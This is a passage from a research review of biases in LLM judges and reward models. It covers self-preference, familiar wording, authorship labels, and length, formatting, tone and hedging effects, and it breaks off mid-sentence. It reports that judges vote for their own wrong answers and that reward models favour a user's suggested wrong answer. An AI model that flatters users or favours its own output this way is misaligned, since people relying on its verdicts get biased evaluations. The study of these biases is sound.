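Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. ILSP, or illegitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when it is worse, and LSP is the same probability when it is better. If Acc is 0.7, ILSP is 0.4 and LSP is 0.8, the bias is 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.2 = −0.02. In 100 comparisons, the judge wrongly votes for its own answer 12 times and wrongly votes against it 14 times. Its overall win rate is therefore 2 percentage points lower than it should be, even though it votes for its own answer 40% of the time when that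 answer is worse.

ILSP alone doesn't show that authorship matters, since the judge might have backed anyone's worse answer. For each comparison that the judge's answer should lose, Roytburg and colleagues therefore find another model's answer that should also lose to the same opponent. The judge compares this substitute with the opponent, and they subtract one vote probability from the other:

excess = P(vote for its own worse answer) − P(vote for another model's worse answer)

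If several models have suitable answers, the comparison uses the average across those models. A judge that votes for its own wrong answers 40% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 38% of the time has an excess of only two percentage points.

They applied this to reruns of four earlier studies, including both 2025 papers by Chen's teams and the 2024 study of summaries. The reruns covered 16 judges, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On AlpacaEval they reused the answers and gold verdicts from *Beyond the Surface*. The table below gives their results for Qwen2.5-Instruct judges in cases where the judge's own answer should have lost to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's. The third column is the second minus the fourth.

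| Judge's size (parameters) | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for others' worse answers | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest model, which had a DBG score of 41.7 points, was choosing almost at random. The 14-billion-parameter model, which had looked nearly unbiased at 2.1 points, favoured its own worse answers by 9.2 points. The control therefore reverses the earlier conclusion about size, because the larger judges made fewer mistakes but a greater share of those mistakes favoured their own answers.

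The effect also disappears for some judges on MMLU. Llama-3.1-8B backed its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, an excess of 0.3 points. Llama-3.2-3B had an excess of −12.6 points, so it backed its own wrong answers less often than other models'. But Llama-3.3-70B had an excess of 23.3 points on MMLU, and Qwen2.5-72B had 19.3. Of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset, 28 kept a statistically significant excess, averaging about 10 points, and 21 had an excess at or below zero.

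Roytburg and colleagues describe the best-known number from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 89.6%, in three conflicting ways. In the introduction, it is the average share of measured self-preference that evaluator uncertainty accounts for. In the abstract, it is the share of self-preference covered by the results that stay significant, which would almost reverse the meaning. In a lay summary on the conference website, it is the share of reported cases in which the signature of true self-preference is absent. The results fit the introduction. The percentage fall from ILSP to the excess, averaged across combinations of judge and dataset, is 89.6% without the four combinations involving news summaries and 93.5% with them.

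That average gives a combination with 20 comparisons the same weight as one with 2,341, and it counts any judge with a negative excess as a fall of more than 100%. The average doesn't mean that nine in ten judges are unbiased. Across the same 50 combinations, judges backed their own worse answers 38.8% of the time on average, and the average excess was 4.8 percentage points.

### Are the substitutes equally bad?

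Two answers can both lose to a third and still differ in quality. A strong model's losing answers may be only slightly worse than the winners, while the substitutes from weaker models are much worse. A strong judge that ignored authorship would then vote for its own losing answers more often than for the substitutes. A weak judge would do the reverse if its substitutes came from stronger models, so differences in quality could produce the whole pattern in the table. They might also explain the strangest results, on news summaries, where GPT-4 voted for other models' losing summaries about 20 points more often than for its own. Those summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and may still have been better than GPT-4's.

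Roytburg and colleagues found that the substitutes' win rates generally tracked the judges' own, with a correlation of 0.85. For the maths, knowledge and programming tasks, they also tried two stricter ways of matching substitutes to judges. One kept only substitutes that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge, so that a judge with a mistaken belief would find both answers equally plausible. The other used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy.

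With the same wrong answer on both sides, three of the 11 judges still favoured their own version: Llama-3.3-70B by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9, with standard errors of about 2.4. The other eight were at or below zero. With the two closest models, the excess was 2.1 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 3.9 for Qwen2.5-32B and again 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B, with standard errors between 3 and 4. Only Qwen2.5-72B was more than two standard errors above zero both times. The second check may be too strict, since the closest models can include the judge's siblings, and a judge that favours its whole family would favour them as well. (Leaving siblings out of the main analysis made little difference.)

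These checks make it unlikely that self-preference is a general trait of LLM judges. The case for it is still good for one large model and plausible for two others. Even these three might favour their own wrong answers because, as strong models, they explain them more persuasively than other models explain the same answers.

The control also casts doubt on a proposed remedy, which is to have judges reason at length before giving a verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues reported that judges defend their errors less when they do this. But when Roytburg and colleagues had judges reason step by step, Llama-3.3-70B's excess on MMLU fell from 23.3 points to 9.7, while Qwen2.5-7B's on MATH500 rose from 9.4 to 18.9.

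### Self-preference in newer studies

Several other studies from 2026 do report self-preference, with newer models and different controls. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that grade one answer at a time against a list of yes-or-no criteria. One might least expect the bias in this format, because there is no rival answer to reject and a program can check some of the criteria. They looked at cases where an answer fails a criterion, and divided how often a judge wrongly passes its own answers by how often it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

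On LiveCodeBench, where each criterion is whether a program passes a particular test, GPT-5's ratio was 20.2. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 6.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1.8, and a few judges had ratios at or below 1. On IFEval, whose criteria are instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference from 1 was significant for only two.

GPT-5's ratio of 20 may reflect only a small difference in error rates, because it was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Wrongly passing 2% of its own failures and 0.1% of other models' would give the same ratio as wrongly passing 20% and 1%. The two sets of failures also differ in how hard they are for GPT-5 to judge. Its own failures all come from problems it got wrong, whereas the other models' failures include many on problems it can solve, where it would easily spot the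 mistake. Roytburg and colleagues set out to correct for this difference.

Pombal and colleagues controlled for difficulty by grouping answers by how accurately the 12 judges graded them on average. GPT-5's ratio stayed near 14 in the two hardest groups, while GPT-oss-120B's fell to 1.1 in the hardest. But a problem that is hard for the average judge isn't necessarily one that GPT-5 got wrong. A closer comparison would use only the tests that GPT-5's own code failed, and measure how often GPT-5 passes other models' code that also failed them.

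Pombal and colleagues also estimated how much the bias changes scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. HealthBench has no answer key, so they compared each judge with the majority vote of five models and subtracted the judge's general leniency. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. Five of the 12 judges gave themselves too few points, but the researchers still see a clear pattern of judges favouring themselves. In a separate comparison on IFEval, self-preference was considerably stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they graded answers against criteria.

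In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) matched answers by score. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded answers by 20 models to 100 prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their average grades were within 0.25 points out of 10. Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones by other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers measured how often it chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a designated answer both times when both answers came from other models.

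Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured those of others. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose itself in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a difference of 30.7 points. The difference for DeepSeek-V3.2 was 22.6 points. At the other end of the range, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose itself in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, a difference of −22.9 points.

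The subtraction doesn't remove preferences for length or style, although Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that it does because these affect both kinds of comparison. Their baseline includes every pair of outside answers twice, with each answer designated once, so a judge that always picks the longer answer has a baseline of exactly 50%. If its own answers are always the longest, it chooses itself 100% of the time and appears to have a self-preference of 50 points, or −50 if they are always the shortest. The baseline does correct for judges that change their verdict with the order of the answers. But the spread from LongCat to Claude could arise because some models write in the style they reward and others don't.

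Models that judge image captions show a similar pattern. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models that accept images caption 4,500 pictures and score their own and one another's captions. After adjusting for each judge's average and spread, they checked whether each model rated its own captions higher than the other judges did. All 12 did, with or without human captions for reference. The adjusted results are in standard deviations, so they don't show how many points a model adds to its own score.

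In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro captioned a photograph of some wood as showing beehives and a beekeeper. Most judges gave this caption less than their usual score, but Gemini gave it full marks. Gemini may favour its own captions, or it may have misread the photograph in the same way when judging. Having it score a matched error, meaning another model's caption with the same mistake, would help to distinguish these explanations.

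### Frontier models

There is less evidence on the most capable models. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5.1, includes a self-preference test. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, the test checks whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 raised theirs by more. Only the label changes, so this is a true counterfactual test, but it would not detect a judge that favours its own reasoning without being told whose it is.

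Two less formal experiments used the models' actual output. *The Quiet Bundling* tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 as coding agents and found that neither rated code from its own company more favourably. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges only slightly favoured stories from their own model family. These results don't suggest a large effect, but the experiments weren't designed to isolate cases where the judge's own answer is wrong.

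Even if a frontier judge had the roughly 10-point excess found in some older models, the effect on a ranking would depend on how often its answers should lose. Under Roytburg and colleagues' formula, a 10-point excess raises the judge's win rate by 10 × (1 − Acc) points, where Acc is the share of comparisons it should win. A judge that should win 90% of its comparisons would gain one point, which hardly matters. A judge facing an equally good rival would gain five points, enough to turn a tie into a 55–45 lead.

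## What triggers self-preference: recognition, familiar wording or a label?

A judge might favour its own answers because it recognises the text as its own, because the wording is close to what it would write, or because it reacts to a label naming the author. The remedy depends on the cause, since hiding authors' names removes the label but leaves the wording unchanged. A judge may also favour its own answer because it still believes the answer is correct, and an experiment on any of the three causes has to rule that out.

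### Teaching a judge to recognise its own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed models pairs of news summaries and asked, in separate prompts, which one they had written and which was better. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. After 500 examples, both models did this with over 90% accuracy, and their preference for their own summaries increased as their recognition improved.

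A rise in self-preference alongside self-recognition doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. As controls, Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies of the model to pick the summary that was longer, was more readable or had more vowels, to always answer "1", or to answer at random. The results for these copies fell on the same line, which the researchers took as evidence that the link wasn't a side effect of fine-tuning. But training on length doesn't teach a model about authorship. If it changes recognition and preference together, the model may be using the same feature of the text for both judgments, with neither causing the other. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully established causation.

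St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, ran a newer version of the experiment with a better control. They trained three open models to recognise their own text, then had them rank answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. After training in the format closest to judging, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions. They also trained GPT-OSS to identify Qwen's text as its own, and it then ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Qwen, trained to identify a larger GPT-OSS model's text as its own, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher.

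Judges come to prefer whichever text they learn to claim as their own, so the training does more than make them better at telling styles apart. It is unclear whether the claim of authorship matters. A judge trained to pick out Qwen's text under a neutral description, such as "written by model B", might come to prefer it just as much.

Judges without special training may recognise a text as their own because they prefer it. St. Amand and colleagues found that models tend to claim text they consider good. When models compared two texts, how often they claimed their own was closely related to how often they preferred it (R² between 0.61 and 0.89, depending on the type of task). Pombal and colleagues found that, on LiveCodeBench, nine open judges wrongly passed their own failing programs 1.88 times as often as those of unrelated models when they recognised the program as theirs, and 0.72 times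 as often when they didn't. This result is hard to interpret because a judge that overrates its own program is likely both to pass it and to claim it.

Recognition may also be too weak to explain much self-preference. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models did little better than chance at naming which of the ten had written a text. Models did better on the easier task of choosing between two texts. St. Amand and colleagues estimated that 21 of 23 model configurations would beat chance on this task against an equally capable rival, 17 of them clearly.

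### Familiar wording

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, and if every token had a probability of 1/2, it is 2. Text with low perplexity is close to what the model would have written, so a model's own answers usually score low.

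Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared judges' choices with people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers could compute perplexities for six of the judges, and four of those favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. When the gap in perplexity between two answers was the same, these four chose their own answers about as often as other models'.

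This evidence is correlational, because Wataoka and colleagues didn't change any answer's perplexity. Predictable answers may also be clearer or less likely to cover subjects the judge handles poorly, and comparing the judge's choices with people's only partly corrects for that. They also had no perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference. GPT-4 agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs where people preferred its answer, but on only 42.5% of the pairs where they preferred the other answer.

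If familiarity fully explained self-preference, a judge would treat its own work and equally predictable work by others alike. Pombal and colleagues sorted outputs into quarters by perplexity. In the most predictable quarter, judges wrongly passed their own failing code 1.48 times as often as other models' failing code (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61). The ratio was close to 1 for instruction-following and medical answers. But a quarter of all outputs covers a wide range of perplexity, so the judges' own code could still be the most predictable code within it.

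Recognition and familiarity are hard to separate because a model could recognize its own text by how familiar it is. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain five models were about the next token while reading. Each was less uncertain when reading its own text than when reading any other model's, and a model could use that difference as a clue to authorship. The difference was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion, so either recognition or familiarity could explain why larger judges show more self-preference.

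### Disguising the author

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) edited judges' answers to try to stop the judges from recognising them as their own. Models answered multiple-choice questions from the QuALITY dataset, about passages of roughly 4,200 words, by choosing an option and writing a short reason. Judges then compared two such answers. The researchers focused on comparisons where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, and discarded verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

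First, a separate model replaced two words in each judge's answer with synonyms, and the judges then picked the correct answer more often. Mistral Small's accuracy in these cases rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and Kimi K2's from 28.8% to 32.2%. Judges that had written neither answer reacted much less to the same edits, and thirty human annotators, who gave 2,500 judgments on 500 answers, saw no difference in quality. This suggests that the edits didn't work by making the answers worse.

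These controls don't distinguish recognition from familiar wording. Mahbub and Feng chose small edits because research on detecting machine-written text suggested that they disturb a text's perplexity most for the model that wrote it. Replacing two words therefore makes an answer less familiar to its author, as well as harder to recognise. Some of the numbers fit familiarity better. Mistral Small identified its own answers only 8.3% of the time before the edit and 7.1% after, so it had little recognition to lose, yet its accuracy rose by 6.7 points. (The recognition figures cover all its comparisons, including those where its answer was right.)

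A test on code shows a similar mismatch. Mahbub and Feng had another model rewrite programs in a different style without changing their output. After the rewriting, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in judging its own faulty programs against GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct ones rose from 22.7% to 54.5%, while its recognition barely changed, from 13.6% to 14.3%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 22 comparisons, so this is weak evidence at most.

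Next, Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. This should have weakened the bias if style caused it, but the judges recognised their own answers and preferred their own wrong answers more often than before any editing.

Mahbub and Feng attribute this to shared belief, meaning that the judge picks the answer it agrees with when the answers don't differ in style. Lack of competence would have much the same effect, since the judge may repeat its misreading of the passage. Roytburg and colleagues also ran their substitute-answer control on this task. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B voted for other models' wrong answers more often than for their own, by 6.5 and 7.6 points, while Llama 4 Scout favoured its own by 6.5. So two of the three judges showed no special preference for their own answers even before any paraphrasing.

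Belief and incompetence explain why the bias survives paraphrasing, but not why it grows. If paraphrasing removes an advantage in style, self-preference should fall to the level that belief alone supports. Paraphrasing may have weakened the competitors' answers, either because the judges rewrote arguments they disagreed with or because the original wording was better. Verdicts from judges that had written neither answer would show whether the paraphrases were weaker. Paraphrasing may also have changed which verdicts Mahbub and Feng discarded. Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answer in 40 of 100 cases, picks the correct one in 30 and wavers in 30. With the wavering verdicts discarded, its self-preference is 40 out of 70, or 57%. If paraphrasing makes ten of the correct verdicts waver, the figure rises to 40 out of 60, or 67%, even though the judge picks its own answer no more often.

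Mahbub and Feng also tested style against belief. They paired the judge's wrong option with a reason written by the competitor, and the competitor's correct option with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option when it came with their own reasoning. This suggests style can outweigh belief, though strong models may simply write more convincing reasons.

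### Telling the judge who wrote it

The effect of a label is easier to isolate because researchers can change the label without changing the text. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on summaries. On one dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label, but the swap had no clear effect on the other dataset or for Llama 2.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the models' writing style from the comparison. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story constraints from a fixed list of 200. Each constraint was a ready-made sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. The same models then rated all 300 selections on four seven-point scales, such as originality and coherence, without being told which model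 had made them. The selections still reflected the models' tastes, since a simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, GPT-5.5 by 0.86 points and Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.51. Much of this difference reflected quality, since GPT-5.5's selections also scored well with other judges. Chae and colleagues adjusted for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's selections, which left a self-preference of 0.181 points. They then excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which used two adjacent scores for at least 81% of their ratings on each scale. The estimated self-preference fell to 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

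Two judges can matter this much because the adjustment can make uniform scoring look like self-preference. Suppose a judge gives almost everything a 6, and other judges rate its selections poorly. The regression predicts that it will score those selections lower, so the 6s count as self-preference. Excluding such judges is reasonable, but the result near zero is still an average. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and allowed the effect to differ between them, the average wasn't significant (p = 0.17), but the standard deviation between judges was 0.41 points. Some judges may therefore favour their own selections while others mark theirs down.

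For the label experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had rated almost equally when blind, one its own and one another model's. The judge rated each selection twice over, once with the label "your own selection" and once with a label attributing it to "another language model". Across 4,800 ratings, the averages were:

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
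|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's, and their true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but they differed in how the labels changed their blind ratings. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections labelled as its own and left the others about the same. GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for selections labelled as another model's without raising those labelled as its own. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other.

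### From story constraints to ordinary answers

Chae and colleagues argue that the blind result counts against familiarity as the trigger, because a judge's own selections should seem familiar to it. But every model chose from the same sentences, and the judges saw them in random order. Perplexity depends on wording, which this design deliberately holds fixed. The blind result is better evidence that judges have no common bias towards their own taste in story ideas. It provides little evidence about how they react to their own prose.

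In ordinary prose, a judge can favour its own answers without a label. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and rank all eight answers to each. With no names shown, every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places. When the researchers showed the real model names on 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, by 0.094 places. The cause of the bias could be recognition, familiar wording, shared medical beliefs or a preference for the kind of answer the judge writes, such as a long one.

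The two label results don't necessarily conflict. "Your own selection" identifies the judge as the author, whereas "Claude Opus 5" does so only if the judge can recognize the name as its own. Real names also carry reputations. Chae and colleagues did find a label effect outside story constraints, on 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of ten and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12, so a label doesn't simply make a judge more generous. Both tasks are matters of opinion, and a label may have less influence on an answer that the judge can check.

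### Where the explanations differ

Several of these causes may operate at once, and in different proportions in different judges. Each makes a prediction that the others don't:

| Cause | Experiment | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Change which text the judge takes to be its own, by training it or steering its internal states, without changing the text's perplexity | The judge's preference moves to the text it now claims |
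| Familiar wording | Reword another model's answer until the judge finds it as predictable as its own but still denies writing it | The judge rates that answer higher |
| Label | Put a false label on an answer whose author the judge has already identified correctly | The score follows the label |
| Shared belief | Show the judge another model's answer that makes the same mistake in unfamiliar words | The judge backs it as often as its own |

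The familiar-wording experiment may be the hardest to carry out, because a judge that finds a text predictable may conclude that it wrote it.

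## How strongly do length and style move verdicts?

Longer answers often contain more useful material, so length is partly evidence of quality. Researchers separate length from quality either by using regression to adjust existing verdicts for length or by editing answers to make them longer.

### Adjustments on leaderboards

Two public leaderboards adopted regression adjustments in 2024. On AlpacaEval, an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model, so a model could climb the ranking by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi, Liang and Hashimoto therefore introduced a length-controlled win rate. They fit a regression in which the probability that model m beats baseline b on prompt x is

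P = σ( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ )

The first term is the general difference in quality between the two models. In the second, ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly verdicts vary with the length difference. The tanh function levels off, so extreme differences in length have little more effect than large ones. The third term accounts for prompts that are harder for one model than for the other. Setting the length term to zero and averaging P over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate. This is an estimate of how often m would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's, with the same models and prompts.

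Suppose the two models are equally good, φ is 0.8, and m's answer to some prompt is one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76 ≈ 0.61, which raises m's chance of winning from 50% to 65%.

Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers, added a similar adjustment called style control:

P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + Σ wₖdₖ )

Here β is a model's strength, dₖ is the difference between the two answers in attribute k, and wₖ is that attribute's weight. The attributes were length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had by far the largest weight.

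Both equations adjust only for the attributes they include. If they omit tone and voters like model A's confident writing, that advantage stays in β_A and counts as quality. The adjustment can also remove real differences in quality. If A's longer answers win because they are more complete, the length term absorbs part of that advantage.

Another weakness is that one length trend has to fit every prompt. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested a comparable correction for reward models, designed by Huang and colleagues, on AlpacaEval prompts. When answers to all prompts were pooled, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among 64 answers to the same prompt, however, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation changed sign in three of the five reward models. Developers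 often use a reward model to pick the best of several answers to one prompt, and the correction didn't reduce the dependence on length for that use.

### The same evaluators, measured twice

The largest recent audit suggests that length now hardly affects verdicts. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026. The correlations between verdict and difference in length were all below 0.011, but they come only from MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers. The judges assessed these with a single pairwise prompt and with their built-in reasoning suppressed. The researchers warn against generalising to other prompts and tasks, but still recommend that people who validate judges stop emphasising verbosity bias under standard pairwise prompts.

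Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five of the same models and got very different results. A language model expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts, and the judges compared each expanded answer with the original. An unbiased judge should call a tie. The last column below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

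| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Net preference for the expanded answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +44 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +40 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +24 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −12 points |

The two judges with the highest correlations in the audit are the only two that didn't favour the longer version. There were only 50 pairs, so Claude's −12 points is a net difference of six verdicts, but the preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be due to chance.

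Differences in quality could be masking such a preference in the audit's correlations, which are also oddly small. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce correlations of around 0.02 in either direction, even if length were unrelated to the verdicts. The 21 values aren't independent, because all the judges evaluated the same pairs, but the fact that none reached 0.011 is still surprising. The way the audit combined the two presentation orders may explain this. If the analysis recorded lengths in the original order but verdicts by position, a preference for longer answers would count as positive in one order and negative in the other, and the two would cancel.

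Reward models also give different results under the two approaches. On RewardBench 2, a standard test set, Fein and colleagues found that four recent reward models tended to give longer responses higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. They then had Llama 3.1 8B expand correct answers to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. Each reward model compared the correct answer, in its short and long versions, with an incorrect answer of ordinary length. The four recent models chose the correct answer 75% to 85% of the time when it was short, but only 56% to 71% when it was long. An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct answer more often when it was long, 84% of the time compared with 50%.

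The same four models therefore score long answers higher in ordinary data but penalise added length when the final answer is fixed. Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to developers' curation of training data to remove a preference for length, which may have overcorrected. However, Llama 3.1 8B could have introduced mistakes while expanding the solutions, and a reward model should penalise those. RATE, which found much smaller length effects than a plain comparison, guards against such errors by comparing two rewrites, whereas this experiment compared a rewrite with an original.

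### Why verbosity results conflict

One reason is that judges have changed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) gave old and new judges the same prompts in October 2026. It tested seven LLM judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Most of these typed models are fine-tuned language models, and they cost far less to run than LLM judges.

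The padding test used 500 questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other. GPT-4 Turbo added redundant phrases to one of them. Earlier tests padded only the worse answer, which can show that a judge favors padding but not that it penalizes padding, so Lukassen and colleagues also ran the test with the better answer padded. The table shows the share of verdicts that favored the better answer.

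| Judge | No padding | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Five LLM judges of 2026 (median) | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Eight typed decision models (median) | 99% | 99% | 94% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favors padded answers, while the 2026 judges penalize them. GPT-6.1 Sol had the largest drop, from 94% to 75%. A tester who padded only the worse answers would have concluded that the 2026 judges were unaffected.

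A judge's capability matters as well as its age. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same innocuous string to answers and measured a verbosity bias of 0.547 for the tiny Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for models from MiniMax. But neither age nor capability can explain why Soumik disagrees with Norman and colleagues about the same five models.

Studies also differ in the words they add. A fixed string adds no content, while Soumik's expansions added detail that some readers might find helpful. The judges do respond to content: when Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. Padding that explains something will therefore make length bias look stronger than padding that only repeats.

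The effect of length also depends on the gap in quality between the two answers. In Lukassen and colleagues' data, the worse answer already lost about 97% of the time before padding, so padding had to outweigh a clear difference to change the verdict. Soumik's pairs were meant to be equally good, so even a slight preference for length can decide the verdict. Lukassen and colleagues' pairs also differed in clarity, which padding harms, so the 2026 judges may have been partly right to mark the padded answers down.

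Prompts could push the results in either direction. Lukassen and colleagues' prompt told judges to ignore length but listed "level of detail" among the criteria, whereas Soumik's baseline prompt was minimal and allowed ties. None of these studies had the same judge assess the same answers both in pairs and one at a time, so the effect of the format remains unknown. Scoring answers one at a time doesn't prevent a length bias, though, since Fein and colleagues' reward models score that way and still show one.

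### Formatting, tone and confidence

Some style effects are larger than the effect of length. Soumik had judges compare answers with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold type. The net preference for markdown was 76 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 40 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 10 for GPT-4o. Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges with strong preferences chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. Two people are too few to represent readers in general, but the gap is wide for most of these judges. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict reduced Claude's preference to 49 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 60.

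Emotional tone had an even larger effect in Lukassen and colleagues' tests. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful while keeping its conclusion. The median 2026 LLM judge chose the better answer 30% of the time after the rewrite, down from 97%, and the median typed decision model chose it 42% of the time, down from 99%. Cheerful rewrites did the least damage. One angry rewrite of a sum about car prices includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?" A judge that rejects this answer is biased if the criterion is correctness, but the judges' prompt also covered helpfulness, and a user might well prefer the calmer answer. The rewrites, which came from an earlier benchmark, may also have made the answers less clear, and Lukassen and colleagues added no human checks of their own. Some rewrites changed almost every LLM judge's verdict and others changed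 almost none, which suggests that much of the effect comes from particular rewrites.

The order of the two answers now affects LLM judges' verdicts much less than it used to. Beyond the changes that a plain rerun produced, swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the 2026 LLM judges, compared with 21 for GPT-4o and 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For typed decision models, it changed between 8 and 24.

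Reward models respond strongly to expressions of confidence. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers to benchmark questions and compared them with wrong answers stated directly. The hedge reduced the five reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The models usually penalised hedging on wrong answers too, where it is useful. On multiple-choice maths questions, the four recent models scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher less than 6% of the time.

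The user's opinion and the order of the options also influenced the scores. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model had previously got right, the model favoured the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Moving the correct option from A to D changed accuracy. The older DeBERTa model favoured the last option, and the four recent models favoured the first over the last. The size of this effect varied greatly between models and benchmarks.

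### When a family's style looks like self-preference

Fein and colleagues also asked whether reward models favour text that resembles a particular language model's writing. For each answer y to a prompt x, they computed

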